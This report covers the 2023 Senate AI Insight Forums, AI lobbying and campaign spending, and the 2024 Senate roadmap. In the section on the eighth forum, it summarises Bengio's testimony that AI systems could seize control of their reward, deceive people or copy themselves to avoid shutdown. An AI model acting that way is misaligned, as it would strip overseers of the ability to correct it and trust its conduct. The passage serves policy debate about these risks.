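The question was too broad to reveal much, because Altman and Krishna could both raise a hand for a government role while disagreeing about licensing. Altman had asked the Senate in May to license the most capable models. Krishna opposed licensing and, in remarks IBM previewed for reporters, warned that it would favor large, well-funded companies. The vote did put the companies on record as supporting some regulation, and Schumer reminded participants of it at the next forum.

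Senators' comments on leaving varied:

- Cory Booker, a Democrat, called the discussion thoughtful and said the challenge would be finding the right role for government, in Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023).
- Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complained that senators were "to sit there and ask no questions".
- John Kennedy, a Republican, told The Washington Times (2023) that senators were not close to agreeing on an overall framework, and hoped they would begin with small steps.
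- Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, had expected a "nothingburger" but said she had learned a lot.

Josh Hawley stayed away. He told reporters that executives supported regulation in concept but balked at specific proposals, according to Communications Daily (2023). He also said Schumer had not brought a significant technology bill to the floor in two years. Krishna's opposition to licensing fits the first complaint, since the framework Hawley had just published with Richard Blumenthal included it. Musk thought a regulatory agency was likely eventually but did not believe Congress was ready to write rules.

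### Extreme risk at the second and eighth forums

Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose institute organized the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, thought the second forum had avoided the most important subject. In FedScoop's *Sen. Chuck Schumer’s second AI Insight Forum* (2023), he describes "a great unwillingness" to discuss existential risks or AGI, and says he was the only participant who really brought them up. In Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, he adds that another speaker recommended not discussing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

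This is one man's account of a session about innovation, and Schumer had planned a separate forum on "doomsday scenarios" since June. Still, separating the topics was a problem if Tegmark was right that superintelligence could arrive within three years, because senators could not sensibly decide how fast to push AI research without considering it.

The separate forum took place on the morning of 6 December, with an hour on risks and an hour on solutions. Schumer began by giving each of the 17 participants up to thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" for AGI. "P(doom)" is AI researchers' slang for the probability that the technology ends in catastrophe, and "p(hope)" is the counterpart for a good outcome.

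Bourgon gave a double-digit figure but said the exact number mattered little because every likely figure was unacceptably high. Stuart Russell rejected the question, arguing that the outcome depends on what people decide to do and is not something to forecast like the weather. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

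Russell said several participants put the probability at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. Without a transcript, nobody outside the room can check this. Even if he was right, money may shape people's beliefs, or people who see no danger may be more willing to invest in AI, and senators could not tell from either explanation whether the danger was real.

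The written statements are more useful here because they give reasons. Senator Chuck Schumer's office posted 15 of them in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.

*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) described several ways people could lose control of AI. Someone might tell a powerful system to preserve itself. Developers might also fail to give a system the goals they intended, because nobody knew how to do that reliably. They trained models by rewarding good behavior but could not check which goals the models had acquired. A capable system might learn to seize control of the reward itself. A system with such goals could deceive people or copy itself to other computers to avoid being shut down. Organizations might also hand over control gradually because AI was faster and cheaper than their staff.

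Bengio wanted developers of potentially catastrophic AI to show that their systems were safe before fully training or deploying them, as drug companies must for a new medicine. Regulators would choose which systems to examine based partly on the computing power used in training. They would also be able to shut systems down and would decide whether a company could release a powerful frontier model for anyone to download.

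Bourgon gave a stronger warning as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the safety of smarter-than-human AI for more than two decades. He wrote that present systems posed no existential threat, but that developers "grow" them through training and do not understand how they work. He thought learning to align smarter systems with human interests might take generations. If companies built such systems before anyone knew how to do this, he thought the most likely outcome was human extinction.

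He therefore proposed an international coalition whose members would pledge not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. Export controls would keep advanced chips from countries that refused to join. Congress could start with a registry of these chips' locations, owners and uses. It could also require companies to report tests for dangerous abilities to the new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, and let the institute halt development in a national security emergency.

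Casado was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, called "AI doomerism" itself a threat, arguing that people who predicted the end of humanity offered little or no data and could frighten Congress into bad rules. He thought licensing would protect large companies from start-ups, and that restricting open-source AI would make software less secure, hold back university research and help China catch up.

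To support his case, he wrote that the industry had recently solved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining why a model reaches its conclusions. This was wrong, as researchers in 2023 could explain only fragments of what large models did. The same limitation weakens his security argument, because outsiders can read open-source code line by line to look for flaws, but a model consists mostly of billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. His point about universities is stronger, because academics can study a model in much more depth when they can download it.

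Bengio and Casado both feared that a few organizations would control AI. Casado proposed letting everyone have the models. Bengio thought that would also give them to terrorists, and instead suggested several publicly funded nonprofit laboratories spread across democratic countries.

They disagreed mainly about who should have to produce evidence. Bengio conceded that nobody could be very confident about dangers that researchers had not yet reproduced in a laboratory. He thought developers should therefore have to prove safety, while Casado thought Congress should not regulate on the basis of speculation. Casado's standard is hard to apply to a system that does not exist yet, since conclusive data might not be available until someone has built it. By Bengio's own account, nobody knew how to make advanced AI reliably follow its developers' intentions, so a strict regulator applying his standard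 might have had to refuse every application. In practice, that would have been close to Bourgon's moratorium.

The forum did not resolve any of this. Some participants wanted to concentrate on present harms such as discrimination and disinformation, which they thought could grow into larger dangers. Russell was disappointed that many people denied the risk while nobody said they knew how to control a system smarter than humans.

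### What the forums handed on

After the first forum, Schumer said the vast majority of the Senate had left knowing much more about AI. More than 60 senators had attended, but most did not return regularly. Jason Oxman, a participant in the fourth forum, estimated that about ten senators besides the hosts attended some of it, on a day when the Senate was also voting on spending bills. Miller lists five besides the hosts at the national security forum and only two, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, at the forum on extreme risk. Congressional staff, who do much of the work of drafting bills, kept coming, so they probably learned more from the later forums than senators did.

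The topics of the last eight forums also became the policy headings of the AI Working Group's May 2024 roadmap. The four hosts had already introduced one bill together in October 2023, S. 3050, which would have created a program to reward people for finding security flaws and required reports on AI in finance and the military, but it placed no safety duties on frontier developers.

Drafting anything stronger was now the committees' job. Senator Todd Young's office had promised at the start, in *Young, Colleagues Host First “AI Insight Forum” with Tech Leaders* (2023), that committees would stay "in the driver's seat" on legislation. Schumer said in his closing remarks on 6 December that the work would continue in Congress (Fortune, 2023). A week earlier, he had told reporters to expect legislation in months, not years. Miller reports that Rounds told the press each committee should now decide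 which issues to take up. The committees had just under 13 months before the 118th Congress ended.

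## Closed doors, lobbying and industry influence

Critics of the AI Insight Forums complained that the public could not watch and that companies had too many seats. They suspected that industry was shaping what Congress did about AI, or was the reason it did so little. Companies could also reach senators outside the forums. The number of organizations lobbying on AI roughly tripled in 2023, and by 2026 AI investors and executives were spending tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections.

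### The dispute over secrecy

In June 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, and Encode Justice, a youth organization, wrote to Chuck Schumer to object to off-the-record meetings on AI for senators. They supported his aim of bipartisan legislation but wanted public hearings and a public record of any risks that senators had identified. They also asked him to publish the senators' briefing materials and to hear from people directly affected by badly designed AI systems.

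Some senators made similar objections in September. Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first forum, told reporters that closed sessions for technology giants set a "terrible precedent" for writing legislation, according to Miller. Josh Hawley, who stayed away, asked why the Senate would take advice from the biggest monopolies and then shut the public out.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who had helped write the 2023 letter, argued in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that secrecy contributed to the failure of bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI and personal data. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg replied that without public hearings, reporters and voters understood little of the proposals or the need to act.

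The televised hearings of 2023 weaken that argument, because they covered licensing in detail and still led to no Judiciary Committee vote on it. Growing public concern did not lead Congress to pass a frontier-AI statute either. In the Pew surveys that Hickok and Rotenberg cite, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026.

Secrecy did cause a narrower problem, because outsiders could not check what people said in the room. Schumer's office published Martin Casado's written statement, so anyone can check his mistaken "black box" claim. Only the people present could challenge an equally wrong claim made aloud.

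Schumer defended the closed doors mainly by saying they let participants speak candidly. After the first forum, according to Senate Democrats, he said participants had talked to each other "unvarnished" and had all learned something. Some participants in later sessions agreed that the talk was frank. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University found the fourth forum more concrete than the executive order Biden had signed two days earlier. At the national security forum, Matthew Biggs, who leads an engineers' union, answered calls for "big bets" on AI by warning against throwing away billions on something nobody was sure about.

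Executives had little reason to admit anything damaging at the closed forums, because competitors, critics and congressional staff were listening and many participants described the discussion to reporters afterward. One of the most damaging disclosures of the period, William Saunders' testimony about weak security at OpenAI, came at a public hearing.

The claim of bipartisan learning is better supported, at least for the hosts, two Democrats and two Republicans who later agreed on a roadmap. It is less clear whether they needed closed doors for that. Hickok and Rotenberg point out that the bipartisan 9/11 Commission held public hearings even on national security. The Senate could also have published transcripts later, though speakers who expected that might have been more guarded.

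### Who was in the room

Before the first forum, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, mocked the guest list as one for staffers who wanted pictures with AI celebrities (Lazzaro, 2023, *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*). More than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote to Schumer because they thought companies were doing most of the talking. Schumer answered critics in a floor speech, calling the group "balanced and diverse" (Axios, 2023). The critics had a point about the first forum, since by Miller's estimate about 60% of its 22 main participants came from high-profile technology companies.

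The later forums had a more mixed group of participants. The table sorts the 143 places at those eight sessions by the first affiliation Miller lists for each participant. The company category includes trade associations, consultancies and law firms, and the academic category includes staff of university research centers. Civil society covers advocacy groups, think tanks and nonprofit laboratories. "Other" covers public officials, retired officers and officials, professional associations and individuals.

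| Forum | Companies | Investors | Academics | Unions | Civil society | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Innovation | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| 3. Workforce | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 4. High-impact uses | 9 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| 5. Elections | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 19 |
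| 8. Long-term risk | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 17 |
| 9. National security | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 21 |
| Total | 52 | 6 | 21 | 13 | 41 | 10 | 143 |

Companies and investors held 58 places, or 41%. Including Miller's estimate for the first forum raises their share to about 43%. They outnumbered everyone else combined at the fourth, seventh and ninth forums. Miller thought the ninth was perhaps the least balanced, because only two civil liberties groups and one union counterbalanced the technology and defense companies.

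Some people do not fit their category well. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, counts as civil society at the ninth forum because he chaired a nonprofit. Margaret Mitchell, a prominent critic of the industry, counts as a company participant because she worked for the AI firm Hugging Face. Reclassifying people like these would change industry's share by a few percentage points.

The companies also wanted different things. Only eight of the 143 places went to people from Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic. Associations of publishers and broadcasters also attended, and their industries were worried about AI companies training models on news without permission. A headcount also doesn't measure speaking time. Several people told Miller that Hoan Ton-That of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable share of it at the fourth forum.

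### Lobbying outside the forums

Federal law requires lobbyists to disclose the issues they work on, but not how much of a client's money went to each, so nobody knows how much companies spend on AI lobbying. Counts of the organizations and lobbyists working on AI are more reliable.

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counts the organizations that lobby on AI. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, gave counts of 158 for 2022 and 451 for 2023, while ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* cited an OpenSecrets figure of 460 for 2023. *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, an OpenSecrets analysis republished by Truthout, gave 774 for 2025. The figures for 2020 and 2024 below are calculated from the growth rates in that analysis.

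The lobbyist counts come from *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen. They searched lobbying disclosures for AI, data centers and autonomous vehicles, and 90% of the lobbyists they found for 2025 mentioned AI itself.

| Year | Organizations lobbying on AI | Lobbyists working on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
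| 2020 | about 148 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | no figure | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 158 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 451–460 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | about 660 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 774 | 3,570 | 26% |

The table counts a lobbyist who reported AI work once in a year the same as one who worked on nothing else, so it shows how widely interest spread better than how intensely anyone lobbied. Many of the clients were hospitals, banks and retailers. Tanglis and O'Grady counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client in 2025 and found that corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists on AI issues, Microsoft had 63 and Meta had 55.

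Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the best dollar estimate, though it covers only outside lobbying firms. These firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025 and nearly $300 million from the start of 2023. The figures overstate AI lobbying in that they can include fees for other issues listed on the same form, but they leave out the lobbyists companies employ directly.

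Lobbying totals for individual companies cover every issue they lobby on. Microsoft reported $10.1 million for 2025, compared with $1.8 million for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, one of the larger civil society groups working on AI. Frontier developers started later but are catching up. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, both records at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that those two and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same three months, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

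Lobbying firms also hire people who know the offices they approach. Tony Samp, who once worked for Martin Heinrich and was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, now leads AI policy at DLA Piper, a law firm whose clients include OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) also describes how the lobbyist Paul Stimers joined Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates at a Senate AI discussion on behalf of the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of the industry.

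### The fellowships funded by Open Philanthropy

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for AI fellows, including some in Senate offices, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

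Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Schumer's three partners in the forums, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal's office had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Photographs showed at least two fellows inside the first forum.

Deborah Raji, who attended that forum, thought the network's focus on human extinction would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and other present harms. She also thought licensing, which some researchers with Open Philanthropy funding supported, would protect the largest AI companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

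Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the organization had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He denied any financial motive and argued that frontier regulation would burden OpenAI and Anthropic while sparing smaller companies. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. However, in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

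Bordelon found some fellows' biographies on Horizon's public website, so Fortune (2023) overstated the secrecy when it summarized his story as one of "covertly wielding influence". His evidence does establish that fellows had access, since they worked for senators who were writing AI policy, and Open Philanthropy expected them to help draft legislation. He did not identify a provision that a fellow had inserted or a senator whose position a fellow had changed. Heinrich's office said the senator made his own decisions, and Young's said its fellow did little work on AI.

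The fellows' funders did not simply represent the industry's views. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, calling it "picking winners". If the network was seeking a licensing law, it did not get one.

### Campaign money in 2026

By the 2026 midterms, two networks of super PACs were spending AI money on campaigns on both sides of the argument over regulation. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

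Its rival, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Public First's donors included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections.

The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier-AI safety. In June's Democratic primary for a House seat, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's figures. Sledge put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores, one of Leading the Future's best-known opponents, lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

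Both networks then became more cautious. By a few days before the general election, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge, who linked this to public anger about data centers and jobs. Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive race, $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, failed. AI super PACs spent $79 million in total. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

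Winning elections is only part of the purpose. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs owe much of their leverage to lawmakers' fear of them. The attack on Bores could discourage other legislators in the same way, even though his successful rival held similar views. Members who avoid a subject rarely explain why, so this effect would be hard to detect. The AI networks formed after the 118th Congress ended, so they cannot have caused its bills to fail.

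### Testing the case for regulatory capture

In May 2023, Gary Marcus warned senators about regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how it might happen in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that put too much weight on some goals. The routes they described are plausible, but interviews with 17 experts cannot establish how often companies succeed.

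The guest lists and the former Senate aides who now lobby make access the easiest of these routes to document. Information probably matters too, because Congress has few technical experts of its own. Zwetsloot told Politico that congressional offices needed such experts partly to avoid being overpowered by corporate lobbyists. ABC News describes lobbyists educating members about AI from a corporate perspective. Leach's study of the hearings does not establish who persuaded whom.

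The evidence that industry set the agenda is mixed. Companies dominated the first and most visible forum, and senators dismissed a pause in AI development as unrealistic. But Schumer devoted a session to extreme risk, and Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing despite IBM's opposition.

Some lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC News that the lack of AI legislation proved the industry's campaign had worked. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbying "effectively throttled" federal regulation. But Congress also passed no frontier-AI statute in 2022, when far fewer lobbyists worked on AI, and most bills on any subject fail. Companies also hire lobbyists because they expect Congress to act, so more lobbying can result from Congress's interest in legislating as well as hinder it.

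Specific changes to a bill are better evidence of industry influence than the lack of laws. In 2025, lawmakers dropped limits on chip sales to China from the annual defense bill. This suited Nvidia, whose lobbyists were working on semiconductor trade, but Bloomberg Government does not show that they caused the change. The same year, senators removed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill after Republican objections, although major AI companies favored a federal standard over separate state rules.

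## The Senate roadmap of May 2024 and its $32 billion

The four senators who ran the forums published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The policy text takes up about 20 of the 31 pages, and most of the rest is a list of forum participants. The senators drafted no new bill, and the Senate never voted on the document. Their most concrete request was for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI, when it was spending about $3 billion on AI research.

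### Eight parts, and how firmly the senators worded them

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group organized its recommendations by the topics of the last eight forums. The table gives examples from each part, with the wording that shows how strongly the senators urged each one.

| Part | Examples of what the senators wanted | Their wording |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | At least $32 billion a year; a shared national computing resource for researchers | "encourages" appropriators to "continue assessing" needs; "passing" a named bill |
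| Workforce | Retraining for workers; changes to immigration rules for skilled scientists and engineers | "development of legislation"; "consider legislation" |
| High-impact uses | Closing gaps in how existing laws apply to AI; a ban on AI systems that give citizens a social score | "consider identifying any gaps"; "consider legislation to ban" |
| Elections | Watermarks on AI-generated election content; company safeguards before the 2024 vote | "encourages" committees and companies to act |
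| Privacy and liability | A comprehensive federal privacy law; rules on who pays when AI causes harm | "supports"; "consider whether there is a need" |
| Transparency and copyright | Disclosure rules for AI products; protection of people's voices and likenesses | "consider developing legislation"; "consider whether there is a need" |
| AI risks | Rules based on what a model can do; a way to decide when testing should be compulsory | "consider"; "develop an analytical framework" |
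| National security | Possible export controls on powerful AI systems; a definition of AGI | "develop a framework for determining when, or if"; "better define" |

None of this wording obliged anyone to act. A committee could decline a request to "develop legislation" and could meet a request to "consider" a subject just by discussing it. The senators gave the committees no deadlines. They also addressed companies directly, for instance by encouraging online platforms to label where content came from, but platforms could legally ignore them.

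Still, the differences in wording show where the four senators agreed. They told committees to "develop legislation" on AI-generated sexual images of children, military careers in AI, drug trafficking and research partnerships with allies, which few members of Congress oppose. They used the same phrase for a few real duties on business, such as making banks use accurate and representative data in their AI models. They used the weaker "consider" or "explore" for liability, disclosure and the testing of AI models, where companies and their critics had clashed at the forums. Participants in the seventh forum had debated a draft bill on digital copies of people's voices, but six months later the senators asked committees to consider whether any such law was needed.

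They named six bills:

- The CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) would authorize the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics access to computing power, data and AI models. It is the only bill the senators plainly asked Congress to pass.
- The AI Grand Challenges Act (S. 4236) served as a model for prize competitions in AI research, as did one section of the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178).
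- The Small Business Technological Advancement Act (S. 2330) would let small firms spend certain federally backed loans on software and cloud computing.
- The Workforce Data for Analyzing and Tracking Automation Act (S. 2138) would have the government measure how many jobs automation destroys and creates.
- S. 3050 was the four senators' own bill. They endorsed its section on finding gaps in the regulation of AI in finance.

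The measures the roadmap endorses would fund research, collect information or help small businesses. None would impose safety duties on frontier developers. The roadmap omits the licensing framework that Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had published eight months earlier. It also omits three election bills that the Senate Rules Committee took up for markup the day the roadmap came out, although Schumer strongly supported them. All six bills named in the roadmap were still pending when the 118th Congress ended.

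### Testing, thresholds and what the committees had to settle

The part on safeguarding against AI risks fills little more than a page. The senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail before releasing them and to hold back any that fell short of "industry standards", but did not say who should write those standards. Sam Altman and Gary Marcus had proposed compulsory safety tests a year earlier, but the senators had not decided whether any model should have to pass one. They asked committees to work out what circumstances would justify making such tests compulsory.

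The senators were clearer about how to sort dangerous systems from harmless ones. They had heard proposals based on computing power, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and how people use a system, but they preferred a "capabilities-focused" approach, in which the rules depend on what a model can do. They said committees should explore "proxy metrics" for abilities that tests could not yet measure. They wanted the rules to change as research advanced, protect companies' secrets and allow innovation to continue. They did not set a threshold or name an ability that would trigger a duty.

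Altman had made nearly the same choice in May 2023, but he had attached it to a license, which the senators left out. Dario Amodei had asked for compulsory tests and for public money to improve the science of testing. The senators took up the request for money, supporting funding for the AI Safety Institute and for standard methods of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

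The roadmap gave Yoshua Bengio less of what he wanted. He had asked that developers prove safety in advance and that regulators control the release of downloadable frontier models. The senators instead asked committees to investigate how open and closed releases differ. On uses of AI, they came close to IBM's position, suggesting "case-by-case" requirements for high-risk uses if existing law proved inadequate. The roadmap therefore left open whether a law should regulate the model or its use.

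The roadmap's boldest ideas about powerful AI are in its national security section. The senators asked committees to work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear weapons data. They also wanted to know whether chipmakers could build security mechanisms into advanced AI chips, which overlaps with Malo Bourgon's plan to track those chips. Finally, they asked committees to define AGI, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and then design a policy.

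One argument for this caution was that tests for dangerous abilities were crude in 2024, and any number written into a statute could soon have been out of date. But Congress often handles that problem by setting a duty in law and letting an agency adjust the details, which is roughly what Altman had proposed. The more likely reason is that the senators were identifying what they called "areas of consensus", and licensing divided both the witnesses and the companies. After the roadmap, a committee that wanted to regulate frontier models would still have had to decide which abilities counted as dangerous, who would run the tests and what result would block a release, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have helped it more than the roadmap did.

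### Praise from industry, disappointment elsewhere

Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected reactions within a day in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. IBM's Arvind Krishna, who had opposed licensing at the first forum, commended the senators and promised to help "bring this roadmap to life". Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was pleased that the roadmap did not call for a single federal AI agency. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation thought the senators had avoided Europe's mistake of regulating before investing, but she wanted more attention to getting businesses and government to use AI.

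Some forum participants were among the roadmap's harshest critics. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said a year of closed meetings had produced a document "stripped of a robust vision for a fairer future". Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University compared the roadmap to a student's report written only to get a passing grade. He complained that the senators favored narrow technical research even though many participants had asked for studies of AI's effects on society. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology accepted that the four senators had named the right risks, but she would judge them by whether they helped pass the protections as well as the spending.

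Civil rights groups objected most to the roadmap's treatment of discrimination. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. The passage containing the third is stronger evidence for the criticism than the count. The senators acknowledge there that "some have concerns" about AI's unequal effects and ask committees to explore the matter, even though Lisa Rice, Damon Hewitt and others had given them detailed evidence about housing, lending and hiring.

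Some of the criticism went too far. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, said the roadmap read as if Altman and technology lobbyists had written it, but it leaves out Altman's best-known request, a licensing agency. Not all the critics wanted more regulation. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, liked much of the package but thought the sections on export controls and classified AI systems catered to "overhyped" fears of catastrophe. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, welcomed the support for a privacy law but regretted that the senators offered little on competition and no plan for an expert regulator.

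Fortune (2024) concluded that senators had "punted" on regulation. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, went further and called the forums "a stalling tactic". Their institute and a dozen other groups then published a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Accountable Tech, AI Now and others, 2024). EPIC (2024), a privacy group that contributed to the report, says it was released on 20 May and had 53 organizations and individual advocates behind it.

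The shadow report is mainly a guide to existing research, with links to 206 resources under eleven headings that include racial justice, labor, competition, immigration and climate change. Each heading has a demand. On privacy, for example, the groups wanted a law limiting how much personal data companies may collect. They declined to analyze the roadmap in depth because they considered it "futile" to engage with a process that had served corporate interests. Even so, they overstated the roadmap's omissions by claiming that the senators had left AI's environmental effects out entirely. The senators wanted federal surveys to cover data centers' energy use and asked committees to address AI's growing demand for power, although their stated concerns were energy costs and competition with China, not the climate.

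The accusation of stalling is harder to judge. Almost eleven months of the 24-month Congress passed between Schumer's announcement of the forums and the release of the roadmap. Accountable Tech, AI Now and others pointed out that Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule, and said he had brought no AI bills to the floor. They linked this to more than $780,000 in campaign contributions he had received from the technology sector. The contributions are better evidence of access than of motive. Committees were free to mark up bills throughout the forums, so the process could have delayed them only if their chairs chose to wait for it. The forums certainly took up time, though, and left less than eight months of that Congress for everything that followed.

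In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer answered for the senators that "it's the committees that do the legislating" and that the roadmap was a foundation for their chairs and senior minority members. He hoped to pass legislation by the end of the year and planned to meet Speaker Mike Johnson to bring in the House. He said some subjects would move faster than others, and he would not hold back bills that were ready. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that earlier that month he had ruled out waiting for "one huge comprehensive plan".

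He was right about how the Senate works, but his answer addressed only part of the complaint, because he did not promise floor time to any particular AI bill. He also said that more than 70 senators had attended at least one forum. If so, those senators had heard some of the arguments, and the remaining obstacles were disagreement and a lack of time.

### Where the $32 billion came from

The senators took their figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commission published its 750-page final report in March 2021. Peterson (2021) noted that the report's spending targets went well beyond those in the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress had passed two months earlier.

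The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a summary of one chapter, recommends doubling non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reaches $32 billion in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). The government had spent just under $1 billion in fiscal year 2020, and five doublings from $1 billion in 2021 give $32 billion. The commissioners observed that this would bring spending on AI research close to federal spending on biomedical research, since the National Institutes of Health had a budget of about $41 billion.

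By the time the senators adopted the target, the government was far behind that schedule. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, publishes the official totals:

| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Official AI research total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.12 billion spent |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $2.98 billion enacted |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.32 billion requested |
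| 2026 | $32 billion | no comparable total |

Spending fell by almost 5% in fiscal year 2024, the year in which most of the forums took place. Funding for the National AI Research Institutes, university centers whose number the commission had wanted to triple, fell from $118.5 million to $69 million. Reaching $32 billion from the 2024 level would have taken another $29 billion a year.

The official totals are also generous. About 40% of the 2024 figure went to projects with another main purpose, such as robotics or data management. NITRD describes the totals as non-defense, but they include military agencies. The core AI funding planned for 2025 included $314 million for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and $233 million for the rest of the Defense Department, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget analysis service. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* states that the government invested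 about $3.3 billion in 2025, but that was the president's request. Congress kept most agencies near their 2024 funding levels that year, so actual spending was probably lower.

The senators broadened the target. The commission had meant research and development, but the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote of "AI innovation" and listed priorities that included repairing buildings at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), giving grants to local election offices, buying new computers for export-control officials and modernizing government services. Some of these already had budgets that NITRD does not count as AI research. The real gap was therefore smaller than $29 billion, but nobody can say by how much because the senators did not divide the money among their priorities.

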